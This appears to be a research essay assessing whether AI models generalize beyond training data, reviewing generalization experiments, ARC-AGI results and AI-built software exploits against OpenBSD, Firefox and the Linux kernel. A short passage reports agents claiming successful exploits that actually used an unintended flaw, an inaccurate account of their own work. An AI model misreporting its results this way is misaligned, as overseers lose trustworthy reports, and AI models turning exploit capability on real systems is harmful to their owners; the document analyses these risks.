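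Skills don't mix at random in real text, though. Many web pages combine Python with web security, while few combine either with organic chemistry. Arora and Goyal allow for separate clusters of texts, such as science or finance, but their theory can't predict how quickly errors fall within each cluster. It guarantees competence only on texts like the training data, and they accept that a model may never learn many skills or combinations. Models become competent sooner at frequent skills and combinations of them. In Arora and Goyal's informal tests, chatbots combined skills less well when the skills were harder or rarer.

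The theory mostly helps the coverage argument by reducing what premise 2 (dense coverage) requires. The data must cover each skill well, but not every combination of skills. The theory helps most where an attack needs common skills, such as reading code, searching documentation and writing a plausible email, and much less where one essential skill is rare.

### When breadth produces a general method

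A model can recombine skills only if each one is in its training data. Some experiments suggest that broad training can also help a model do tasks outside the range it trained on.

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, using small transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models. In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, without changing the model's parameters. In their main experiment, each task was a hidden list of ten numbers. Each example gave ten input numbers and an answer, found by multiplying each input by the matching hidden number and adding the results. After seeing up to 50 examples, the network had to work out the answer for a new set of ten numbers.

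A list of ten numbers can also be seen as an arrow in ten-dimensional space. Goddard and colleagues gave all the arrows the same length, so their tips lay on a sphere, and tasks were similar if their arrows pointed in similar directions. They then trained only on tasks within a certain angle of one pole, a region called a cap. A 90° cap covers half the sphere, and a 180° cap covers all of it. They trained twelve networks on caps from 15° to 180° and tested each one on tasks all the way to the opposite pole.

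With caps smaller than about 120°, the networks did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse outside it. With larger caps, they did about equally well everywhere, even on tasks near the opposite pole, which could be almost 60° away from anything in training. The threshold stayed near 120° whether the network had two, three or ten layers, and it hardly changed with the number of dimensions. It rose to about 135° when Goddard and colleagues added random noise to the answers.

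The networks on either side of the threshold seem to have learned different methods. Those trained on large caps performed much like least squares, a standard statistical technique that can recover any hidden list from enough examples. Those trained on small caps did better than least squares when the prompt held only a few examples, because they could use the fact that the hidden list was near the pole. This shortcut presumably helps very little once the range of tasks includes most directions, so the networks learn the general method instead.

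The networks generalized only because they didn't fit their training data in the statistically ideal way. If an ideal statistician were certain that every task came from the cap, then given examples from the opposite pole, they would settle on the nearest task inside the cap and get the answers wrong. Many of the networks did better than that, including some with caps as small as 45°.

The number of tasks mattered too. Goddard and colleagues trained another 480 networks, varying the angle and the number of different tasks, from 4 to 2,048. With few tasks spread over a large cap, the networks did badly even on new tasks inside it. With more tasks, a smaller cap was enough for the networks to learn the general method.

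The networks had seen most of the sphere before they generalized to the rest, so the results don't show that a model can master a whole field after seeing a modest part of it. A 120° cap covers 75% of an ordinary three-dimensional sphere and about 94% of a ten-dimensional one. With the noisy answers, the 135° cap covers more than 99% of the ten-dimensional sphere. The networks still had to generalize a long way, because some arrows outside the 120° cap are nearly 60° from any inside it, and arrows that far apart are not very similar. The results are therefore strong evidence that a model can generalize without complete coverage, but rather weak evidence that patchy coverage is enough.

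Breadth also helped in an experiment closer to what language models usually do. In *Internalized Experience*, Long, Dai and colleagues (2026) built small worlds with fixed rules about which actions are possible and what each one does, such as a world where a gripper moves blocks. They recorded what happened in these worlds and fine-tuned (trained further) a language model with half a billion parameters on the records. They did the same with standard planning problems and with records of computer programs running.

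Researchers studied whether a model learns rules better from many different examples or from fewer examples repeated more often. They increased the number of different starting examples from 50 to 1,600 but kept the number of training steps the same, so the model saw each example less often. Then they tested it on new examples that followed the same rules.

| What the model had to do | Accuracy with 50 starting examples | Accuracy with 1,600 |
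|---|---|---|
| Pick the possible actions in an invented world | 39.0% | 61.8% |
| Predict the next state of an invented world | 20.8% | 46.3% |
| Predict a program's output | 19.2% | 28.6% |
| Predict a program's output, given the order in which its steps ran | 18.0% | 37.0% |

Accuracy also rose in 12 of the 13 planning domains, while in the other it stayed near zero. This is a small example of premise 3, since the rules were the same and only the instances were new. The model learned the rules better from varied examples than from repeated ones, but it still got most of the program outputs wrong. Adding more types of action, another kind of breadth, lowered accuracy when the amount of training stayed the same.

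Long and colleagues found a more surprising effect when they varied the length of the training records. The model had to predict the state of an invented world after 1, 4, 8 or 16 actions. When it trained only on single actions, it was right 32.3% of the time on average across the four lengths. When it trained on sequences of one and four actions, it averaged 91.6%. Even if it was perfect on those two lengths, it must have averaged at least 83% on sequences of 8 and 16 actions, which were not in its training data. So training on just two short lengths was enough for the model to handle much longer sequences. This is only modest support for premise 4, because these worlds followed fixed rules and nobody in them was trying to stop the model.

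### Coverage as a cause of generalization

The coverage argument allows for a model with broad coverage and weak generalization, but these experiments suggest that with enough coverage of the right kind, a model may start to generalize well, at least within a family of related tasks. So a sceptic who accepts premise 2 for hacking, for example, can't assume that generalization in hacking will stay weak.

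This also makes it harder to infer safety from gaps in the training data. If a model could only interpolate between similar examples, a developer could look for dangerous tasks unlike any in the data and expect the model to fail at them. A developer who used this check on Goddard and colleagues' networks would have expected them to fail at the missing tasks, but the networks solved them. Removing dangerous material from the data may also fail, because a model may be able to use the remaining data to infer what was removed.

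It is much less clear when this would happen in a large language model. Goddard and colleagues knew exactly how much of the task space their networks had seen because they had built the space themselves. Real tasks can't be measured by angle, and they acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to measure the similarity of more complex tasks. Nobody knows, for example, whether the web covers a small or a large part of computer security.

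The paper also cites studies in which transformers mostly failed on other kinds of change, such as a change in the rule that links examples to answers, even after varied training. Extra layers didn't lower the threshold, which suggests that size alone may not make up for narrow data. But the paper only compared networks with two to ten layers, so this is weak evidence about models thousands of times larger.

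Long and colleagues used a model that had already gone through ordinary pretraining, so their results concern how it adapts to new rules and don't show how a model first learns to reason. In *Benchmark Shadows*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to ordinary pretraining by training a model with about 0.6 billion parameters from scratch on roughly 1.2 trillion tokens. In one version, the data was varied throughout. In others, the first half was narrower, either because it repeated a tenth of the examples ten times each or because another model had rewritten the text in more common words and simpler forms. They report that varied data led to better generalization, while data concentrated on what benchmarks test mainly raised scores on narrow tests. This model, too, was far smaller than the leading ones.

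The small experiments show that training on broad data can make a model more general, but they can't show how much generality the largest models have gained this way. General ability seems more likely to have a separate threshold for each family of tasks than a single threshold overall. The huge variety of text on the web might be expected to carry any large model past a single threshold, yet in late 2025 Sutskever still thought that the best models generalized dramatically worse than people. With separate thresholds, a model could be past the one for common kinds of programming, where the web has many varied worked examples, and well short of the one for laboratory techniques that few people have written down.

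## Where does skill built on broad coverage break down?

Researchers need to know what a model trained on to find out where its skill ends, but most companies keep that secret. The clearest results therefore come from open models and from small models that researchers trained themselves.

### Good at the test but not at the subject

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training text of the language model Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates of test questions. One test question asks for a short program that turns a list of lists into a single flat list. The test's solution keeps a pile of items still to process, while a program in the training text calls itself on each inner list. The two programs look quite different, but a student who had learned the second could answer the question.

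The search covered about 260 gigabytes of text, made up of all of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and a random 1% of its pretraining data. For each test question, software picked out the training items closest in meaning, and another AI model judged which of them were duplicates. Every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, had at least one duplicate. In a set from the competition site CodeForces, 76% of the problems had one, and easier problems were more likely to. Developers usually try to keep test questions out of training data by filtering out matching strings of text, but none of the standard filters removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

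Spiesberger and colleagues regard both figures as lower bounds, partly because they searched so little of the pretraining data. That is probably right for MBPP, but 76% could be too high for CodeForces. The AI judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of pairs that people had marked as non-duplicates, and it checked at least 100 training items per problem. At that rate, a problem with no real duplicates would have a 99.7% chance of at least one false match. A second AI model rechecked the accepted pairs, which must have removed some of these mistakes. It is safer to count only the closest training item for each problem, and for CodeForces 28% of these were judged duplicates. Even with 5.5% false matches, about 24% of the problems would have a real duplicate. For MBPP, about 40% of the closest items were judged duplicates, far more than false matches could explain. So premise 2 (dense coverage) looks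 solid for basic programming, and plausible but less certain for competition problems.

Spiesberger and colleagues then measured how duplicates affect a model. They split a test in half, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 on reworded versions of one half, and checked its accuracy on the original questions in the other half. As a control, they also checked its accuracy on a related test. They did this for MBPP, MuSR, which asks about short stories such as murder mysteries, and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles.

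| Test | Unseen half, before | Unseen half, after | Related test, before | Related test, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 86.2% | 28.3% | 29.3% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 36.2% | 50.1% | 49.3% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 53.6% | 55.3% | 67.0% |

The model improved as much on the half of MuSR it hadn't seen as on the half it had, while training on text that was merely similar in topic hardly helped. The model must therefore have learned how to do MuSR questions in general, rather than just remembering answers. But it got no better at a related test, a set of detective puzzles. This is shallow generalization, in which gains extend to unseen items of the same test but not to related tests.

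The evidence that the gains stop there is weaker than it looks. On the detective puzzles, Olmo 3 scored close to the roughly 24% expected from random guessing, and a model that starts so low can improve quite a lot without its score changing. The control for ZebraLogic consisted of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues accept that flat scores on these controls are only weak evidence against wider gains.

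MBPP doesn't fit the pattern. Training on reworded versions of its problems also raised the model's score on HumanEval, a different set of short programming problems, from 55% to 67%. The increase is only a little over twice its standard error, so some of it may be luck. But with exact copies of the MBPP problems, the HumanEval score fell to 49%. Perhaps a model learns more of the underlying skill from seeing a problem in another form than from seeing it again word for word.

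ZebraLogic is the clearest failure. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data already contained at least 49.5% of the test's puzzles word for word (its developers have since fixed this). Yet the model solved only 37% of them before the experiment, and reworded puzzles didn't help. So premise 3 (coverage gives competence on new instances) can fail even when much of the test is in the training data, at least in a small model.

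Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a more realistic level of duplication, mixing 500 MuSR duplicates with 10,000 ordinary training examples. Three small models still did 10 to 11 percentage points better on unseen MuSR questions than versions trained without duplicates, though part of the gap for Olmo 3 arose because the comparison model got worse. The level was realistic for basic Python, since it came from MBPP, but the search had found no natural duplicates of MuSR. The experiment therefore shows what would happen if training data covered murder mysteries as well as it covers Python exercises.

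Shallow generalization is nearly all that premise 3 of the coverage argument requires, even if it disappoints anyone hoping that benchmarks measure intelligence. This result doesn't show how much tasks outside the laboratory can vary and still count as "the same test." MuSR's stories follow a common pattern, and if company networks resemble each other about as closely, shallow skill could be enough to attack a new one. It won't be enough if each network is more like a separate test.

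Spiesberger and colleagues raise a similar objection to their own work. Developers might try to bring every common task into the training data, and the usefulness of today's models may show that shallow skill is good enough in practice. They call the objection valid but reply that developers should then admit they no longer keep training and test data apart, and that even perfect interpolation may not work as well in practice as real out-of-distribution generalization. They also worry that people will read their results as debunking AI. They think benchmark gains are partly shallow, "not that they are illusory".

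### New behaviour and new structure

In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) invented a tiny programming language to get complete control of the training data. Each program takes one number and applies at most six operations, such as multiplying or taking a sine. They listed about 7 million different programs, then gave small transformers 1,000 input-output pairs at a time and had them write the program that produced each set.

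Two such programs can be similar in behaviour, if their graphs have similar shapes, or in structure, if they arrange their operations in similar ways. For example, x + x and 2x behave identically but have different structures. Voigt and colleagues measured the distance between programs in both ways. For each measure, they trained a model only on programs from the 80% nearest the centre, then tested it on new programs from that region and from the remaining 20%.

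New behaviours did not lower the model's success rate. It wrote a correct program on its first try 13.1% of the time both inside and outside the region. New structures lowered the first-try rate from 18.8% inside the region to 13.0% outside. Voigt and colleagues correctly describe this as a drop of over 30% in relative terms, but the absolute drop is 5.8 percentage points. When they allowed ten tries, the rate fell from 41.6% to 30.5%.

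This suggests that a model can often get new results out of familiar structures but has more trouble when the solution itself needs an unfamiliar structure. Using a known technique on a network nobody has attacked before is mostly the easier case, while inventing a new kind of technique is the harder one. Premise 3 requires only the easier kind of generalization, though a 13% success rate is poor support for it.

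Voigt and colleagues also compared different kinds of broad training data. A model trained on programs chosen for their varied behaviour solved 30.5% of test programs chosen the same way, but only about 10% of those chosen in other ways. A model trained on programs that varied in both behaviour and structure solved about 19% of every kind of test program, which was more consistent but below the first model's best result.

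Among programs unlike those in the training data, the models mostly solved the ones that were closer to some training example. Larger models did better, but each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the computing power, and they still did worse on programs with new structures. From this, Voigt and colleagues suspect that the high scores of leading models on programming tests are often interpolation, because an internet-sized data set contains something close to almost any test problem. If so, this supports premise 2 for programming. But the models they tested had at most eight layers and had to answer without working through the problem first. Leading models usually do work through it, and Voigt and colleagues say they can't tell how much this would change the results.

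### When the wrong rule is easier to learn

Some failures appear only when a model faces unfamiliar situations. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* and conclude that "coverage can hurt". By coverage they mean the range of rules a model can express and how much text it can look at, not how broad the training data is. Their result still matters for the argument about broad training data, because it shows how a model can succeed on every familiar case without learning the right method.

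They consider a learner that always chooses the shortest rule that fits its training examples. Suppose the correct rule takes *k* bits to write down, and the learner sees *n* random examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new cases from the same source is at most

(*k* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / *n*.

If a 1,000-bit rule fits all of 100,000 examples, there is a 99% chance that its error rate on new cases from the same source is below 0.7%. This bound holds because there are relatively few short rules, and a bad one is unlikely to fit every example by luck. It doesn't cover cases from a different source.

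In one of their examples, a learner has to accept strings that consist of some 0s followed by the same number of 1s. It trains on every string of up to four digits, of which only 01 and 0011 qualify. The rule "accept only 01 and 0011" gets every training example right and may well be shorter than a rule that counts digits, but it wrongly rejects 000111.

In longer problems, the text around a step can provide a similar shortcut. A model that reasons by chain of thought writes all its working into one growing text and can look back at any of it. Yang and colleagues compare this with a recursive model, which works on each sub-problem in a separate text and brings back only the answer. They prove that if the chain-of-thought model has found a rule shorter than any rule that uses only the sub-problem, it will get at least one sub-problem from its training wrong when the surrounding text changes.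 Otherwise the same rule would also work with no surrounding text, which would make it a rule that uses only the sub-problem, and no such rule is that short.

To test this, Yang and colleagues trained six-layer transformers to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions, keeping only the last digit of each result. The chain-of-thought model and the recursive model were both nearly perfect on problems whose working was up to 595 tokens long. On problems 25% to 50% longer, the chain-of-thought model's accuracy fell to 24.5%, while the recursive model still got 99.3%. At more than twice the training length, the chain-of-thought model got about 10% right, roughly what guessing a digit would achieve.

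Yang and colleagues also planted clues in the working that always matched the answer during training. The chain-of-thought model scored at least 99.7% on new problems where the clue still worked. When the researchers broke the link between clue and answer, its accuracy dropped to between 0.3% and 14.7%, depending on the clue. In most cases it gave the answer the clue suggested. The recursive model had no access to the clues, and it kept at least 86% accuracy on all six versions.

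A developer who tested the chain-of-thought model on ordinary problems would have thought it had mastered them. More data of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because the shortcut fitted that data perfectly. Broader data could help only if it included cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. This is a problem for premise 3, and also for premise 4 (joining tasks needs nothing further), since a long attack would put familiar steps into unfamiliar surroundings. But the experiment also points to a remedy that doesn't depend on the data, which is to give each sub-problem its own context. Yang and colleagues note that many current AI systems already do this. The experiment used tiny models doing artificial arithmetic, so it doesn't show how often large models rely on such shortcuts in real work.

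### Familiar tasks with altered rules

Researchers who can't see a model's training data can still change the rules of a task that the data almost certainly covers. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) did this with eleven tasks, for example by asking GPT-4 and other models of the time to add in base nine instead of base ten, or to follow Python code in a version of the language that counts from one instead of zero. The models usually did better than chance, but much worse than under the normal rules. Later work on programming, cited by Voigt and colleagues, found that renaming the variables in a problem or changing its context could severely reduce performance even though the logic stayed the same.

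Those results are good evidence that models of the time depended on the usual version of a task. They are weaker evidence about current models, because a company can easily generate millions of base-nine sums once it knows its model struggles with them. A test of how well models handle new tasks has to be hard to prepare for, and Chollet tried to build such a test.

### Three generations of puzzles

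Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet published in 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and none needs more knowledge than a young child has. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. For years, larger language models did little to raise scores.

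In June 2024, Chollet told Patel he was sceptical that a language model would solve 80% of the puzzles within a year. If one did, he would want to know how. He admitted that training a model on millions or billions of similar puzzles might work, but he would still call that memorization. One team had already scored 35% with a small model trained on millions of generated puzzles. But the team also trained the model further on the examples in each test puzzle before the model answered it, and Chollet said that without this step such a model got only 1% or 2%. The same technique reached 53.5% in the 2024 competition. Late that year OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, impressed Chollet by adapting to new puzzles.

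ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that take people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), the best entry in that year's competition solved 24% of them. Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 31% at 81 cents per puzzle. Extra software that repeatedly checked and revised its answers raised that to 54%, at $31 per puzzle.

Chollet and colleagues concluded that current reasoning models can reliably automate a kind of task if the pretraining data covers the knowledge it needs and there is some way to check the answers. Human reasoning, they added, isn't tied to knowledge in this way. Their conclusion is notable support for premises 2 and 3 because they doubt that current models are close to AGI, but it adds the condition that answers can be checked. That condition matters because a hacker finds out quickly whether a password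 worked, while someone making a weapon may have to wait weeks to learn that a step has failed.

Their report also describes an exception, a program called CompressARC that solved 20% of an ARC-AGI-1 test set with no pretraining. It trains only 76,000 parameters, starting from scratch on each puzzle and learning from that puzzle alone. Some adaptation to new problems evidently doesn't need broad coverage, although the program took about 20 minutes per puzzle and few real tasks are so neatly defined.

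The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how a company could overcome the puzzles' protection against memorization. The company asks a model to invent new puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then trains the model on the successful reasoning and repeats the process. After millions of puzzles, the hidden ones would resemble something the model had already practised. By April 2026, the foundation believed something like this had happened with both earlier versions, deliberately or not.

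Their main evidence is a passage of reasoning by Gemini 3. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, and the testers hadn't told it which number stood for which colour. Yet it wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which matches the standard colour scheme for these puzzles. This shows that the model recognized the format, which isn't surprising, since Chollet had put hundreds of practice puzzles online years earlier. It doesn't show that the model had practised on millions of them.

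### From 0.5% to 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with small games. A player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and has a few possible actions, but no instructions and no stated goal. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. To check that the games were novel, the designers asked whether one program could solve two games with less than half the code of two separate solutions, which would mean the games were probably too similar. People can solve all the games, and a player's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with them. The best AI system scored 0.5% at release.

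In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on games that ARC Prize doesn't publish, using the Standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task, and the Standard one lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the same harness. Astra's better-known 99.9% came from the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, wrongly compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%.

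Even with that correction, the rise on the Standard harness is very large. On the Provider Adapter harness, Astra also used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could solve the games.

The harness affects results so much that March's low scores were never a clean measure of how models handle novelty. Sol averaged 13.3% on the 25 public games in ARC Prize's evaluation, but 85.1% in a harness described in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026). That harness has the model write a small program that predicts what each action will do, then correct the program whenever a prediction is wrong. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the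 official harness. Sol solved all six levels with its reasoning retained and long conversations condensed.

Sol had the same training data on every harness, so a gap in coverage can't explain why it did so badly on one and so well on another. It had the ability all along, but the Standard harness kept removing its memory of what it had worked out.

### Practice or adaptation?

It's still unclear where the ability came from. Models may have learned to adapt to unfamiliar games, or companies may have trained them on a great many similar ones, a possibility Chollet warned of in 2024.

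*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports nearly perfect results on the 25 public games, but warns that the models came out after the games did and may have trained on material about them. Hiding a game's name doesn't solve this, because a model might recognize the game from how it looks and behaves. The 85.1% score has the same weakness. Astra's scores on unpublished games are much better evidence, but those games could still leak, because ARC Prize has to send them through companies' systems to test their models. Chollet and colleagues acknowledged this risk with ARC-AGI-2.

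OpenAI could have prepared Astra for this sort of game without seeing any of the hidden ones. Software can check whether a player has won, so the method of inventing, solving and checking puzzles would work for games too. OpenAI also had time to do this, since the first public games came out in a developer preview in July 2025, more than a year before Astra's result. Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter harness with its reasoning effort set to none, roughly what one would expect from a well-practised player. Outsiders can't confirm whether Astra was trained this way because they don't have the training data.

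The records of Astra's play look more like adaptation. It invented a compact notation for each game to keep track of objects, rules and plans. In another harness, where it could run code, it built new tools as it played. In a maze game, it started with a program for finding its way around, then added one for combat and another for moving guards. Because of the designers' novelty check, a solution to one game is also unlikely to work in another, but they checked only their own games, not the millions a company might generate.

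These explanations are compatible. Programming is among the skills best covered in training data, and Astra used it to turn an unfamiliar game into a familiar kind of programming problem. This would be recombination at the moment of use, which Chollet thought classic deep-learning models couldn't do. A model that can do this doesn't need to have practiced each new situation, as long as it can describe the situation in code and check the description against what happens.

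Neither explanation is reassuring for safety. If Astra adapted, leading models handle some kinds of novelty at least as well as ordinary people. If it relied on heavy practice, a company managed to cover, in little more than a year, a kind of task that its designers had tried hard to make impossible to prepare for. In that case, a gap in coverage might last only until a company decides to fill it, at least where software can generate the practice and check the results.

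ARC Prize says that Astra's result is meaningful progress toward generalization but not proof of AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the open-ended real world. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers also object to the role of OpenAI's own harness. These limits matter most for premise 4, because a game stays the same after a player figures it out, while a security team may notice an intruder and change its defenses.

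### Problems that nobody has solved

A model cannot solve an unsolved mathematical problem by recalling the answer, because no training data can contain an answer that nobody has found. The research organisation Epoch AI built FrontierMath Erdős from 68 such problems, and a run on a fixed budget solved two. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol has solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks that had been open for decades.

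Mathematicians hadn't solved any of the 68 problems, so the system's 66 failures don't show that AI extrapolates worse than people. The two successes show that the system can do more than retrieve answers, but not how far it went beyond its data, since a proof can be new and still combine methods that mathematicians have published many times. As with Voigt and colleagues' programs, the difficult step may be finding a structure nobody has used before. A solver can also check its result in mathematics, which Chollet and colleagues consider essential.

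### Is weak extrapolation still a fair assumption?

Astra presumably needed far more training than any person gets, but it then learned most levels of an unfamiliar game in fewer actions than people did. Sceptics have often taken the fact that models need far more training data than people do as evidence that models also cope badly with anything new. That inference was reasonable in 2024, but Astra's result makes it much weaker.

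The results on small models still matter because they show that skill can fail beyond the range a model was tested on, that unfamiliar structures are harder than unfamiliar results, and that a model can get everything right for the wrong reason. But nobody has repeated those experiments on a leading model with known training data, and the small models mostly lacked the long reasoning and external memory that improved scores on the games. Extrapolation probably remains weak where examples are scarce, feedback on each step is slow, or the rules keep changing, but it is no longer safe to assume that it's weak everywhere.

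Assuming that models extrapolate poorly is still useful for asking what they could do despite that limit. But anyone who uses poor extrapolation to rule out a particular harm needs recent evidence about that harm. A 2023 result about sums in base nine isn't enough, and even the 0.5% figure from March 2026 was badly out of date by September.

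## How much that is new does hacking require?

Companies have run their newest models on real software and published how many flaws the models found, how many they could exploit and what it cost. Hacking therefore has more recent evidence on premise 2 (dense coverage) and premise 3 (competence on new instances) than any other dangerous field. The numbers are large, but using them to test those premises requires knowing how far each result went beyond what people had already published.

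A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, an exploit is a program that uses it, and a patch is a repair. An attack can be new in at least four ways:

1. It can use a known type of flaw in unseen code. A new shopping site might make the same database mistake as thousands of older sites.
2. It can be a new chain of known steps. An attacker might use one flaw to get a limited account and another to take over the machine, when nobody has used those two together.
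3. It can use a new technique, a way of exploiting flaws that nobody has tried before, even if the flaw itself is of a familiar type.
4. It can use a new class of flaw. In January 2018, researchers announced Spectre and Meltdown, which let attackers steal secrets through the way processors guess ahead to save time. Few programmers had ever thought they needed to guard against that.

Finding a known type of flaw in unseen code takes only the modest generalization in premise 3, while building a new exploit chain takes recombination. Finding a new class of flaw takes extrapolation almost by definition. Inventing a new technique probably does too, although some techniques that seem new are new combinations of old ones. Voigt and colleagues' small models did worse when a solution needed an unfamiliar structure, so we should expect AI to be best at finding known types of flaw and worst at inventing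 new techniques.

### What WannaCry needed

On 12 May 2017, a program called WannaCry began encrypting files on Windows computers and demanding money to unlock them. It spread by itself and within days had reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Hospitals in England cancelled thousands of appointments, and several car factories stopped work.

The WannaCry attackers, whom the US and British governments later linked to North Korea, didn't have to discover anything. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw in March, and in April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published an exploit for it, reportedly written by the US National Security Agency. The attackers combined this exploit with ordinary ransomware, so the attack was at most a new chain of known steps. It worked on machines whose owners hadn't installed the two-month-old update.

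NotPetya, which struck the following month, was more elaborate. It combined the same leaked exploit with password theft and first got into companies through an update to Ukrainian tax software. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion.

These attacks partly support premise 1 (catastrophic harm breaks down into ordinary tasks). They did billions of dollars of damage with very little novelty, but neither is known to have killed large numbers of people. The hard part of WannaCry was the exploit, which the attackers got from a leak. An AI system would make such attacks much easier if it could write the exploit itself.

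### Known types of flaw in unseen code

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected companies and open-source developers, so that they could repair their software before similar models became common. Anthropic's own researchers report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) that the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

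The oldest of these flaws was 27 years old and let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Searching OpenBSD took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 in total, and turned up several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. In FFmpeg, a widely used and thoroughly tested video program, Mythos found a flaw that everyone had missed for 16 years, though it would be hard to exploit.

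The age of these flaws makes them sound more novel than they are. The individual flaws were new, but Carlini and colleagues looked mainly for a type that programmers have known about for decades, mistakes in how programs handle memory. They chose this type partly because a standard tool can confirm such flaws automatically. This meets the condition Chollet and colleagues set for reliable automation, that there must be some way to check the answers. When Anthropic sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found, every one was real.

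A model cannot have memorized a flaw that nobody knew about, so these discoveries are good evidence for premise 3. There is also direct evidence for premise 2. When the researchers asked Mythos to exploit a set of known Linux flaws, in a few cases it referred to published walkthroughs, so the web contains the whole attack for some flaws.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because more than 99% of the flaws had no patch in April and Anthropic kept the details secret. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its documents so that it can later prove it had them. Security contractors it hired reviewed 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating for 89%, but these reports were probably not typical, because Anthropic sends the most severe ones to reviewers.

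OpenAI published a larger study in November, on the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs Android phones and much of the cloud. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), one group of AI agents picked out the 7% of the code that ordinary users can reach and that matters for security. A second group found 2,308 possible flaws there within 12 hours. Other agents tried to trigger each one on an isolated machine and succeeded with 1,724. Exploit-writing agents then produced 1,169 working exploits for 948 distinct flaws, each of which lets someone with a limited account take full control of the computer.

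The 7% came to about 2.8 million lines of code, according to ENTER.CO's *OpenAI: su IA encontró 948 exploits de privilegios en Linux*, so the agents found roughly one such flaw in every 3,000 lines. ENTER.CO also reports the results of a July run with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A third run used a hardened kernel that gives attackers less to exploit.

| OpenAI's run | Working exploits | Total cost | Cost per exploit |
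|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel, July | 166 | $513,690 | $3,095 |
| Linux kernel, October | 948 | $1,213,430 | $1,280 |
| Hardened Linux kernel | 21 | $32,936 | $1,568 |

Hacking contests have paid $20,000 and $70,000 for one exploit of this kind. OpenAI used those prizes to value the October exploits at between $18.9 million and $66.3 million, though nobody would pay full price for all 948 at once. A better comparison is Google's kernelCTF, which pays outside hackers for breaking the hardened kernel and had accepted 26 previously unknown exploits of this type in 2026. OpenAI's agents made 21 in 112 hours, although they worked on an adapted version and Google hasn't judged the results.

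TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* notes that some of the 948 flaws weren't new and says the study reads partly like marketing. By the end of OpenAI's ten-day analysis, Linux developers had patched 61 of the flaws, had patches on the way for 43 more and were publicly discussing 299. That leaves at least 545 that apparently nobody else had raised.

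In an early run the agents claimed 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of these took control through an unknown flaw other than the one the agent was supposed to use. OpenAI then added an independent check. This kind of mistake hardly matters to an attacker, because the exploit still works.

The effects are also visible outside the companies. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (2026) reports that Google's threat intelligence group counted 5,045 newly disclosed vulnerabilities in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, and that the number Google rated high-risk rose from 131 to more than 350. Linux kernel releases used to fix about 500 vulnerabilities each, and TechSpot (2026) reports that they now fix close to 2,000. AI probably explains much of the increase, but some of the extra reports may come from people looking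 harder.

### From a flaw to a working attack

A flaw does no harm until someone writes an exploit for it, which often means chaining several flaws together. Mythos improved most on earlier models at writing exploits. Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in Firefox but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos, it wrote 181 working exploits and got partial control in 29 more attempts.

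The test used a copy of part of Firefox without the browser's outer layers of protection, so 181 isn't the number of ways into a real browser. But in a separate case, Mythos chained four flaws to get past a browser's protections as well. It also found a flaw in software that cloud companies use to keep their customers' systems separate, but couldn't write a working exploit for it. In one try at each of about 7,000 places where data enters open-source programs, Mythos took complete control only ten times. Two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, never did.

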